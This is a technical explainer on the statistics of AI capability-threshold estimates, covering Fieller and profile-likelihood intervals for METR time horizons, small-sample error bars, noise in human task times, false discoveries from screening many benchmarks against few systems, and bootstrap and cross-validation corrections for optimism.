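Dividing by an uncertain number gives lopsided results. If b is 0.6 and could be off by 0.3 either way, dividing by 0.9 shrinks the answer by a third, but dividing by 0.3 doubles it. The interval is therefore already lopsided on the log scale, and converting it back to hours stretches the upper side further.

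Fieller's theorem, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, gives an interval that respects this. Take any candidate value θ for log h. If θ is correct, a − bθ should be zero apart from estimation error. The interval keeps every θ for which

(a − bθ)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_a² + θ² s_b²)

where s_a and s_b are the standard errors of a and b. This version assumes that the errors in a and b are independent; the full version has one more term for their covariance.

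For Claude Opus 4.6, a threshold of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 give a value of about 1.49 for *a*, which corresponds to an 82% success rate on one-hour tasks. The table shows how the interval depends on the standard error of the slope, assuming a standard error of 0.15 for *a*. The standard errors are invented, but the interval in the second row is close to METR's actual interval.

| Standard error of the slope | 95% interval for the threshold |
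|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6.5 to 27 hours |
| 0.12 | 5.3 to 67 hours |
| 0.25 | 3.7 hours to 93 years |
| 0.35 | more than 3.1 hours, with no upper limit |

The lower limit hardly moves because the AI system succeeded on many shorter tasks. The upper limit depends on how certain it is that success declines as tasks get longer. Once the standard error of the slope passes about 0.31, the slope's 95% interval includes zero. A flat curve never falls to 50%, so the threshold then has no finite upper limit. Strictly, the interval in the last row also includes some implausibly short thresholds, from curves on which success rises with task length.

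The usual shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With the second row's figures, this gives an interval from −1 to 25 hours. Working on the log scale and converting back avoids the negative time and gives 4 to 36 hours, but the upper limit is still only about half of Fieller's.

An alternative is the profile likelihood. For each candidate threshold, the analyst finds the slope that makes the results most probable and records the log-likelihood. The interval consists of every threshold whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best. This works even when Fieller's method can't be used. System D, which failed only the 16-hour task in the first section's invented table, has an infinite best-fitting slope with no standard error, but its profile interval runs from about 3.6 hours to about 315. The 1.92 cut-off comes from large-sample theory, so with five results those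 limits are only a rough guide. When the data include repeated runs or families, the analyst has to scale down the log-likelihood to match the effective sample size, or the interval will be too narrow.

The bootstrap produces lopsided intervals without any formula, because each resample has its own slope. But some resamples contain too few failures on long tasks to give a sensible curve. Zhao checked every resample for separation, failure to converge and slopes of the wrong sign, and set aside any interval if more than 5% of its resamples failed these checks. Quietly discarding the bad resamples and keeping the interval would be worse, because many of them put no upper limit on the threshold.

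METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 also had a wide interval. A comment under the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* gives the estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its task set from 14 to 31, but Claude Opus 4.6 then passed many of those too. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

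Adding tasks would narrow the interval, but slowly. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher estimated that cutting the original 170 tasks to 32 would widen the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. By the same rule, halving an interval takes four times as many tasks. The rule doesn't account for the length of the added tasks, which matters because another hundred ten-minute tasks would do little to lower an upper limit that depends on failures on 20-hour tasks.

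A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous level of ability needs the interval's upper limit, which the data determine least well. If the interval has no upper limit, an accurate report gives only the lower one, such as "at least 3 hours", because a central estimate would look more exact than it is.

### Error bars from a few dozen tasks

Many evaluations report a success rate on a group of tasks instead of a threshold. The standard error bar relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. For a success rate p on N tasks it is

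p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. The intervals contained the true rate even less often when the sets were smaller.

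The formula fails most visibly near 0% and 100%, where results on dangerous tasks often lie. The table shows four methods applied to a set of 20 tasks.

| Method | 18 of 20 passed | 20 of 20 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

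When an AI system passes all 20 tasks, the normal approximation gives an error bar of zero width, as if the system could never fail. It also gives zero width when a system fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, though the Wilson interval allows a true success rate of up to 16%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains the true success rates that are compatible with the result, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of from the observed score. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. With S successes in N tasks, this gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is its middle 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary.

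Their simulations gave the Bayesian method a small advantage, because its starting assumption matched the way they had drawn the true rates. When they tried true rates that didn't match, the Bayesian intervals got worse, but were generally no worse than those from the normal approximation.

None of the four methods in the table accounts for related tasks. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, the usual clustered standard errors also gave intervals too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. They had simulated the data from that model, so this is a best case for it.

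The bootstrap also did badly, which is more worrying for thresholds. Its intervals fell short both for simple success rates and for the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that, like a threshold, isn't a simple average. The tests didn't include METR's procedure, which uses 228 tasks, more than in the sets where the problem is worst. But for an AI system near the top of METR's range, the upper limit depends on about 30 long tasks, and a 95% interval there probably contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

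The natural extension is a Bayesian success curve, which starts from plausible ranges for the threshold, the slope and the differences between families. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fitted Bayesian item-response models to METR's data. This approach always gives a finite interval, even for System D. But when the data don't provide an upper limit, the limit comes from the starting assumptions, so an analyst should try several sets of assumptions and report how much the upper limit changes.

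### Errors in the human times

All these methods treat the human time for each task as known, but METR's times are rough. People made 558 timed attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original set, and only 286 succeeded. In the current set, 29% of tasks have no usable timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for them.

Barry measured the random part of the error by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with the times people later achieved. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation was 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an expert's estimate, which correspond to the factors of about 3 and 4 given in the previous section. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.39, so 80% of such averages should be within a factor of 1.65 of the true length.

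Barry's correction in the previous section, which added noise and extrapolated back to zero, is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". At each of several noise levels, Barry created 200 altered copies of the data, refitted the curve to each, and fitted an exponential trend to the thresholds. For Claude Opus 4.6, the trend rises by about 57% when the added noise variance equals the variance already in the data. Running the trend backwards by the same amount lowers the original threshold by 36%, to the 7 hours 38 minutes given earlier. As a cruder check, Barry capped every task at eight hours, reasoning that several of the long tasks probably take at least that long. This cut recent AI systems' thresholds by 10–15%.

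SIMEX changes the estimate but, as Barry used it, doesn't give a new interval. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the thresholds, and the intervals became 14% wider. If that figure applied to Claude Opus 4.6 on a log scale, an interval of 5 to 66 hours would become roughly 4.4 to 84 hours. The increase is modest because independent errors in the 228 task times partly cancel, so METR's published intervals are only slightly too narrow on this count.

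Errors that all the tasks share don't cancel. The success curve depends only on the ratio of t to h, so if every human time is twice as long as it should be, the threshold is too. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the thresholds by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

One such error comes from leaving out failed attempts. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, it would have taken them longer than that to finish, but METR's average uses only the successes, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the thresholds rose by 28–47%, which would put a 12-hour estimate at between 15 and 18 hours. SIMEX lowers the same estimate by about a third. The two corrections don't contradict each other, because they address different problems, but an analyst who made only one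 would report a misleading improvement.

METR suspects that its times are also too long because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional doing the same work in an ordinary job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an experiment with METR's own software in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A threshold of 12 hours therefore means 12 hours for a capable newcomer, and calculating an interval from METR's data does not convert it into hours for an expert who knows the code.

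Most of this matters less for trends over time, because an error that multiplies every threshold by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would be an exception. If METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easier ones, and thresholds would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data needed.

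## Screening many candidate measures against few outcomes

The last two sections estimated thresholds for one AI system at a time. An analyst who wants to find the score above which AI systems start to show some outcome, such as completing a simulated network attack, may have only a dozen systems to compare. Candidate measures are much easier to find. Any benchmark score, composite index or property such as training compute can serve as one, and once the figures are in a table, testing another measure takes seconds.

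### Eight systems and forty measures

Suppose eight AI systems attempt the attack and three complete it. The analyst ranks the eight by a measure that has nothing to do with the outcome. Three successes can occupy eight places in 56 different ways, all equally likely, and in only one of them do the successes take the top three places. A useless measure therefore has a 1 in 56 chance, about 1.8%, of dividing successes from failures perfectly. If the analyst had named that one measure beforehand, a perfect split would be fairly good evidence that it mattered. With 40 independent measures, the chance that at least one splits the systems perfectly is

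1 − (55/56)^40 ≈ 0.51

The table gives the same calculation for other samples.

| AI systems | Systems showing the outcome | Perfect split by one useless measure | Perfect split by at least one of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 in 8 | over 99% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 in 56 | 51% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 in 792 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 87% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 in 1,140 | 3% |

Testing twelve systems of which five succeed protects far better against measures that match the outcomes by chance than testing twenty of which one succeeds. This is a problem for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators most want a threshold when only one or two systems have shown the outcome.

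The figures also assume that the analyst counts only a high score as the warning sign and accepts no misclassified systems. If a low score may count too, which is tempting for something like a refusal rate, the 51% becomes 77%. If the analyst instead accepts one misclassified system out of eight, 8 of the 56 orders qualify, and the chance that at least one of the 40 measures passes rises to 99.8%. For twelve systems and five successes, allowing one mistake raises the chance from 5% to 46%.

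The problem remains even if the list includes a good measure. Suppose one of the 40 determines the outcome and always splits the systems perfectly. There is still an even chance that at least one of the 39 useless measures also splits them perfectly. An analyst who picked at random among the perfect measures would choose the real one 72% of the time.

Combining measures makes a lucky fit even easier. Eight systems can produce 256 patterns of success and failure. A cut-off on one measure, in either direction, can reproduce 16 of them. A cut-off on a weighted sum of two measures, which is a straight line across a plot of the systems, can reproduce 58. With seven measures, weighted sums can reproduce all 256, so a perfect fit provides no evidence.

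The statistician David Freedman described the regression version of this problem in 1983. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) recounts his finding that unrelated variables often look highly significant when there are nearly as many variables as data points. His demonstration used 100 rows of data, with one column for the outcome and 50 for the predictors. If all 51 columns are random numbers, a regression on all 50 predictors will explain about half the variation in the outcome. The standard F test of the whole regression is still valid at this stage because it allows for the number of predictors.

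The problem arises when the analyst drops the weak predictors and refits the regression. If the analyst keeps every predictor that is significant at the 25% level, about 12 of the 50 remain. In theory, the second regression still explains about 36% of the variation, and its F statistic is about 4, compared with about 1 for unscreened noise. The F test cannot account for the 38 predictors the analyst dropped.

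Later simulations suggest how much data is needed to avoid this. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, studied a procedure that adds predictors one at a time. (L. S. Freedman is a different statistician.) They found that false positives become a practical concern when there is more than one candidate for every four observations. Forty measures on eight systems exceeds that ratio by a factor of twenty. Having some real predictors among the candidates doesn't help much. When Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, mixed real predictors with noise, a large share of the selected variables was still noise in most samples.

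### What counts as a candidate

Ten benchmarks, each scored in two ways and compared with two definitions of the outcome, give an analyst 40 chances to find a correlation. The choice of score can matter more than the choice of benchmark. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 AI systems forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury in a simulated strategy game, then compared accuracy with a general capability index. More capable systems did better when only the probability that a quantity would pass a set level was scored (rank correlation 0.50), but worse when the whole range of values in the same forecasts was scored (−0.51). Merrill and colleagues published both results, but an analyst who tried both scores and published only one could have supported either conclusion.

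Choosing which cases to include has a similar effect. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether their new measure of communication between AI systems tracked accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.03 across 46 criteria for judging mathematical writing, but 0.35 when they kept only the 14 criteria on which their AI judge had reached a minimum accuracy. They also report trying eight variants of the labels and using the one that worked best. Leaving out criteria that the judge couldn't assess is defensible, since there is little accuracy there to track. But the 0.35 comes from a favourable selection, so it isn't a reliable estimate for new criteria.

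### Benchmarks that rise together

The calculation for 40 measures assumed that they were independent, which real benchmarks are not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Correlations between different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as high as those within a subject. (This agreement is the reason Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single index, which the section on composite measures covers.)

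If the measures have nothing to do with the outcome, correlation among them makes a false discovery less likely. Forty measures that always rank the systems identically are equivalent to one measure, so the chance of a perfect split is 1.8% instead of 51%. For partly correlated measures, the chance is between the two. But when a false discovery does occur, several correlated measures are likely to share it, and an analyst could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

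A calculation in *Is Capability a Liability?* shows how correlated measures can make evidence look stronger than it is. Merrill and colleagues used six types of question about the strategy game. They expected more capable systems to do worse on the four types where a quantity often declines, and better on the other two. All six correlations had the expected sign. Their main text gives the chance of this as 1 in 64, which treats each sign as an independent coin toss. In the appendix, they warn that the true chance is higher, because all six types of question concern the same games, so errors on one type tend to go with errors on another. Only one of the four negative correlations was statistically significant on its own, and two were close to −0.1.

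### Older failures and newer successes

A more serious problem is that scores on almost every benchmark rise with the model's release date. Epoch AI points out that AI systems released far apart in time will fall in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and it would be hard to find a test that put those two in the wrong order.

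In this invented example, the outcome appears only in the three newest systems.

| System | Month of release | Hacking score | Maths score | Translation score | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 30 | 61 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 41 | 60 | no |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 47 | 68 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 27 | 45 | 70 | no |
| 5 | 12 | 34 | 58 | 73 | no |
| 6 | 15 | 52 | 71 | 79 | yes |
| 7 | 18 | 49 | 76 | 82 | yes |
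| 8 | 21 | 63 | 80 | 81 | yes |

All three scores separate the successes from the failures perfectly, but so does the month of release. The 1 in 56 chance no longer applies, because it assumed that a useless measure would rank the systems at random. A measure that rose steadily over the period will almost certainly produce a perfect split, whatever it measures. Release date is therefore a confounder, because it is correlated with both the scores and the outcome.

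For someone who only wants to predict the next system, the translation score could give adequate warning of hacking ability as long as developers keep improving everything at once. The score would fail for a system that broke the pattern, such as a small model trained heavily on security work. If a ninth system scored 55 on hacking, 56 on maths and 72 on translation, the hacking score would predict success and the other two would predict failure. The first eight systems give no basis for choosing between these predictions, so testing the ninth would be more informative than testing another system that was better at everything.

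An analyst can reduce the confounding by comparing systems of the same age. Suppose the analyst finds pairs of systems released in the same month, only one of which completed the attack. A useless measure gives the successful system the higher score in half of such pairs on average. With three pairs, it has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all of them right, and 40 independent measures would almost certainly include at least one that did. With six pairs, the chance falls to 1 in 64, and a perfect result would be about as strong as the evidence that the original eight systems seemed to provide. Since few companies train frontier systems, six such pairs may not exist.

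Related systems also reduce the effective sample size. Merrill and colleagues found that their 28 systems came from 16 lines of releases. Some were different sizes from one release, and others differed only in whether a reasoning mode was on. To check their main result, that more capable systems make worse long-range forecasts, they drew one system at random from each line and repeated this 10,000 times. The correlation was negative in every draw. The eight-system example would fail such a check if its three successes were one language model at three settings. There would then be one success among six systems, and a useless measure would have a 1 in 6 chance of a perfect split.

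Experiments are a better solution where they are possible. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their capability index varies with release date, training methods and model design, so a correlation across systems can't show which of these is responsible. They therefore also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, at two sizes, each with and without the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Both the larger size and the extra training made long-range forecasts worse on simulated epidemics that grew quickly and then collapsed. Release date can't explain the difference, because all four versions belong to one generation.

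### When a measure splits the systems perfectly

A perfect split looks like the best possible result, but it makes the threshold harder to estimate. The usual method is to fit a logistic curve to the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − c)))

Here x is a system's score, c is the threshold and k is the slope. In the example, the highest-scoring system that failed, System 5, scored 34 on hacking, and the lowest-scoring one that succeeded scored 49. If the threshold is halfway between these scores, at 41.5, the curve gives System 5 a 32% chance of success when k is 0.1, 2.3% when k is 0.5 and 0.06% when k is 1. Each steeper curve fits the results better, so no finite slope is best, a situation statisticians call separation.

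When a measure classifies every system correctly, software often stops at a very large slope and reports an even larger standard error. The measure may then fail the standard significance test. Firth's penalised method, described in the section on penalised regression, gives a finite slope.

The software will probably report a threshold close to 41.5, the midpoint of the gap between 34 and 49, but a vertical jump from 0 to 1 anywhere in that gap fits all eight systems equally well. If the curve isn't vertical, the threshold could lie outside the gap, because a system slightly above the threshold might fail by bad luck. The profile likelihood method from the previous section gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 52, which is a rough guide with only eight systems. Only systems that score near the gap can narrow this interval much. A ninth system scoring 90 would add almost nothing, but an unfinished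 version of System 6, saved partway through training, might be very useful.

The analyst also cannot choose among the three measures by how well they fit, because all three fit the observed outcomes perfectly. The maths threshold lies between 58 and 71, and the translation threshold between 73 and 79.

### Choosing the cut-off from the data

When the scores of successes and failures overlap, analysts commonly try every possible cut-off and keep the one that performs best. Medical researchers have long done the same with blood tests and questionnaires. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against the practice in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, and Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei later wrote that a cut-off chosen this way "leads to serious bias". They also object to splitting a continuous measure in two at all, because this discards information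 and weakens the analysis. A cut-off of 42, for example, separates scores of 41 and 42 but groups 42 with 90.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in real patient data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The PHQ-9 scores depression from 0 to 27. They combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated them as the whole population. They measured accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with major depression who scored at or above the cut-off, and specificity, the share of people without it who scored below the cut-off. A cut-off of 8 gave the highest sum of the two, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

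Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best cut-off in each. These cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the correct cut-off of 8. On average, the samples overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.6. When the researchers applied a fixed cut-off of 8 to every sample, the average errors were less than one point, so the bias came from searching for the best cut-off in each sample.

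The search causes two separate errors. The cut-off may be in the wrong place, and its accuracy in the sample may be better than it would be on new people. The optimism can be split accordingly:

optimism = (accuracy in the sample − accuracy of the best cut-off in the population) + (accuracy of the best cut-off in the population − accuracy of the chosen cut-off in the population)

For the sum of sensitivity and specificity, the first bracket averaged 7.0 points in samples of 100. The second bracket can't be negative, because no cut-off beats the best one in the population, so the full optimism averaged at least 7.0 points. Samples that chose the right cut-off, 8, still overstated sensitivity on average, because a sample is more likely to choose 8 when chance has made 8 look good.

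The two errors shrink at different rates. With samples of 1,000 people, the first bracket fell to 1.2 points, but the selected cut-off was 8 in only a third of the samples and ranged from 5 to 11. Near the best cut-off, a small change gains about as much sensitivity as it loses in specificity, so several cut-offs perform about equally well and the choice among them depends on chance. An analyst could therefore have a fairly unbiased estimate of a rule's accuracy and still know little about where the threshold is. The location may matter more to a company that plans to add safeguards when a new system crosses the threshold.

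Researchers can easily mistake this scatter for a real difference. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended the new cut-off for their own population. An evaluator who finds that newer AI systems show an outcome at lower scores than older ones should first ask how much the threshold would have moved by chance.

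A sample of 100 people in this experiment included about ten with depression, which is more than the total number of AI systems in most of the examples above.

*Beyond Modified Transudates* (Lopes, Sampaio and colleagues, 2026), a veterinary study, followed the better procedure of fixing the cut-off before collecting new data. The researchers had earlier used 50 fluid samples to choose a cut-off of 7.54 on an index for detecting feline coronavirus, and specificity in those samples was 100%. When they applied the same cut-off to samples from 176 other cats, specificity fell to 88.1%. Some of the fall came from bacterial infections, which the first set had left out. Without those, specificity was 61 out of 65, or 94%. The original 100% also came from only about 23 virus-free samples, too few to rule out a true figure as low as 85%.

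### A capability floor from three weak systems

Merrill and colleagues also proposed their own threshold, a "capability floor" at about 115 on Epoch AI's index, below which systems often can't do the forecasting task. The task required five percentiles in a fixed format, and a system passed a set of questions if at least 80% of its answers were usable. To extend their study to weaker systems, they tested three more, and two of these failed every set they attempted. Many of the unusable answers contained commentary on how to make a forecast instead of the forecast itself. The table also includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest system in their main study.

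| AI system | Capability index | Question sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 113 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 114 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 0 of 6 |

A floor at 115 misclassifies both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. A floor between 113 and 114 would misclassify only Llama, and one anywhere in the 12-point gap between 116 and the next score in the study, 128, would misclassify only GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four systems are too few to show which floor is better, or whether the index predicts usable answers at all in this range.

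The pass mark adds further noise because a model close to it can pass or fail by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers to 15 of 19 housing questions and 9 of 12 hyperinflation questions, and would have passed both sets with one more usable answer on each. Qwen passed one of its sets with 82 usable answers out of 100, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 73% to 88%.

The three added systems are also all small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Perhaps small models are worse at keeping to a format, whatever their index. None of this undermines the main finding about stronger systems, and the floor appears only in an appendix, to explain why the study stops where it does. But as an estimate of a threshold, the floor shows little more than that some systems with an index of 116 or below had trouble with the format.

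### Fitting 1,270 curves to 14 systems

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* compares one measure with a very large number of outcomes, which carries the same danger of picking out chance results as comparing many measures with one outcome. Spangher and colleagues took 1,270 concepts that people use to judge writing, such as whether a joke ends in a surprise. For each concept, they plotted how closely each AI system agreed with the consensus of the others against an index of the system's capability. Most of the curves had 14 points, one for each system.

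They sorted the curves by shape. For 884 concepts, agreement was still rising with capability. For 321, it levelled off at or above a reference level set by simple rules that a computer can check. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below the reference. They call these 65 concepts "bounded" and suggest that language models of this kind may be unable to convey them fully, however capable the models become.

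With 14 systems and no real trend, a rank correlation above 0.46 occurs by chance about one time in twenty. Spangher and colleagues started with 1,347 curves, so about 67 would exceed 0.46 even if capability made no difference. The general upward trend is clear, because a single pattern across the systems explains 80% of the variation in the results, compared with 9% in shuffled data. The shapes of individual curves are much less certain. When the researchers varied the results within their measurement error, a bounded concept kept its label only 65% of the time on average.

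They ran several checks that suit a small sample of systems.

Among bounded concepts, 23% concerned identity and social groups, compared with 6% of other concepts. To see whether chance could explain this difference, the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times within each subject area, such as humour or peer review. The pattern held up, as did two of the other four they tested. Another pattern had looked convincing when they pooled all the subjects, with an adjusted p-value of 0.013, but the figure rose to 0.31 when they shuffled within subjects. Differences between subjects had produced the apparent pattern, much as release date can create an apparent link between a benchmark and an outcome.

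Each curve was refitted without its most capable system and then used to predict that system's result. The median error was 0.062, less than half the error from using the average of the other systems. Fitting an S-shaped curve to every concept gave a smaller error, 0.051, than using the data to choose between an S-shaped curve and a straight line. Without the strongest system, 12% of the labels changed, and about a third of the concepts that had levelled off at the reference level were reclassified as rising. The link between bounded concepts and identity was no longer statistically significant. This check is especially relevant to capability thresholds because an evaluator usually wants to predict the performance of a system stronger than any in the sample.

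The 14 systems were fairly small open models, so the researchers also tested GPT-5.6, a far more capable model. All 65 bounded concepts stayed below the reference level. This result is better evidence for the concepts as a group than any of the fitted curves, because the researchers fitted those curves without data from GPT-5.6.

A separate experiment in the same paper shows why a finding should be repeated on another system. The researchers added examples to the descriptions of 449 concepts and looked for improvements larger than the usual noise. They found 43 with one AI system and 42 with another, but only four concepts improved with both. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about four concepts by chance. Spangher and colleagues describe the four as "thematically coherent", since they concern novelty and craft, but four concepts picked by chance from 449 could easily seem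 to share a theme.

The labels depended most on how the researchers measured capability. Their index came from 240 test items. Its correlation with an outside leaderboard was about 0.65 across six systems, and rose to 0.87 when they left out one system that had trouble with the format of some items. With five systems left, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.99, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the index is sound.

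They then rebuilt the index from the same test items but combined the sub-scores differently. The new version ranked the 14 systems almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but placed the four strongest much closer together. As a result, 30% of the labels changed and the number of bounded concepts fell from 65 to 12. When they used evenly spaced ranks instead, the number rose to 273. Whether a curve seems to level off depends on how far apart the strongest systems are on the scale, which a ranking doesn't show.

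## Measuring optimism with cross-validation and the bootstrap

An analyst who has screened many candidate measures can use internal validation to estimate, without testing new AI systems, how much the screening inflated the result. The two main methods are the bootstrap and cross-validation. Both work well with a few hundred observations and a handful of measures, but poorly with eight AI systems and forty measures.

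### The bootstrap correction

Medical researchers most often use a bootstrap correction named after the biostatistician Frank Harrell. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, describe the procedure, which comes down to these steps:

1. Carry out the full analysis on the original sample and record the apparent performance.
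2. Draw a resample of the same size from the original sample, with replacement.
3. Repeat every step of the analysis on the resample, including the screening of measures and the choice of cut-off.
4. Score the resulting rule on the resample, then score the same rule, unchanged, on the original sample.
5. Subtract the second score from the first.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times or more. The average difference is the estimated optimism.
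7. Subtract the estimated optimism from the apparent performance.

The bootstrap treats the original sample as the population and each resample as the analyst's sample. A rule fitted to a resample partly fits chance patterns in it, so the rule usually does worse on the original data. METR's hierarchical bootstrap also resamples, but it measures how much the estimated threshold varies across resamples rather than how much accuracy a rule loses.

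Suppose an analyst has 40 AI systems, half of which completed a simulated attack, and tries several benchmarks to predict which ones did. The best rule predicts success for systems with a hacking score of 43 or more, and it classifies 34 of the 40 correctly. The table shows five invented resamples.

| Resample | Rule chosen | Correct in the resample | Correct in the original 40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
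| 1 | Hacking, 47 or more | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 | Coding, 61 or more | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | Hacking, 43 or more | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | Maths, 70 or more | 37 | 29 | 8 |
| 5 | Hacking, 38 or more | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 35 | 31.6 | 3.4 |

The estimated optimism is 3.4 systems out of 40, or 8.5 percentage points, so the corrected accuracy is 76.5% instead of 85%. Screening selected a different benchmark in two of the five resamples. If the analyst had kept the hacking score throughout and varied only the cut-off, the estimate would have left out most of the optimism from screening.

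The same steps work for other measures of performance, including the calibration slope. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, define the slope b through the equation

true log odds = a + b × predicted log odds

An ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration slope of 1 on its own data. If regressions fitted to the resamples have an average slope of 0.7 on the original data, the estimated optimism is 0.3 and the corrected slope is 0.7. If the intercept *a* is zero, a system that the original regression gives a 95% chance of completing the attack would really have about an 89% chance.

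### Allowing for the overlap

A weakness of Harrell's method is that it tests the rule on the original sample, which isn't new data. On average, a resample contains about 63% of the original systems, so most of the systems used to test the rule were also used to fit it.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. A rule that memorises the result of every system it has seen and tosses a coin for the rest has an apparent accuracy of 100%, but an accuracy of 50% on new systems. When the analyst fits it to a resample and scores it on the original data, it gets right the 63% of systems it has seen and half of the remaining 37%, for a total of about 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, and the corrected accuracy is 82% instead of the true 50%.

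The statistician Bradley Efron proposed scoring each rule only on the systems missing from its resample. Those scores tend to be too low, because the rule has learned from fewer distinct systems than the original one did. Efron's .632 estimate compensates by mixing in the apparent performance:

estimate = 0.368 × apparent performance + 0.632 × performance on left-out systems

For the memorising rule this gives 68%, which is better than 82% but still far too high. Efron and Robert Tibshirani later proposed the .632+ estimate, which gives the left-out systems more weight when the overfitting is severe. It first measures the relative overfitting rate,

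R = (apparent − left-out) / (apparent − chance)

where "chance" is the performance to be expected if the measures had nothing to do with the outcome. The weight on the left-out systems is then

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

and the estimate is (1 − w) × apparent + w × left-out. The memorising rule does no better than chance on left-out systems, so R and w both equal 1 and the estimate is 50%.

In the 40-system example, suppose the rules classify 70% of left-out systems correctly. The .632 estimate is then 75.5%. R is 15/35, or 0.43, which raises the weight to 0.75 and gives a .632+ estimate of 73.7%. Harrell's figure was 76.5%. In a moderate case like this, the choice of formula therefore matters much less than repeating the screening.

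### Split samples and cross-validation

The simplest check is to set aside part of the sample. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, describes a lymphoma study that did this well. The researchers developed several kinds of predictor on two-thirds of their samples, chose one, and only then looked at the remaining third. The drawback is that both parts are small. With twelve AI systems, the held-out third contains four, so the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

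Cross-validation uses every system for both fitting and testing. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides 40 systems at random into ten groups of four, fits a rule to nine groups and tests it on the tenth, then does the same for each of the other groups. Another random division would give a somewhat different result, so it is better to repeat the procedure with new divisions and average the results. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 as the accepted number of repeats.

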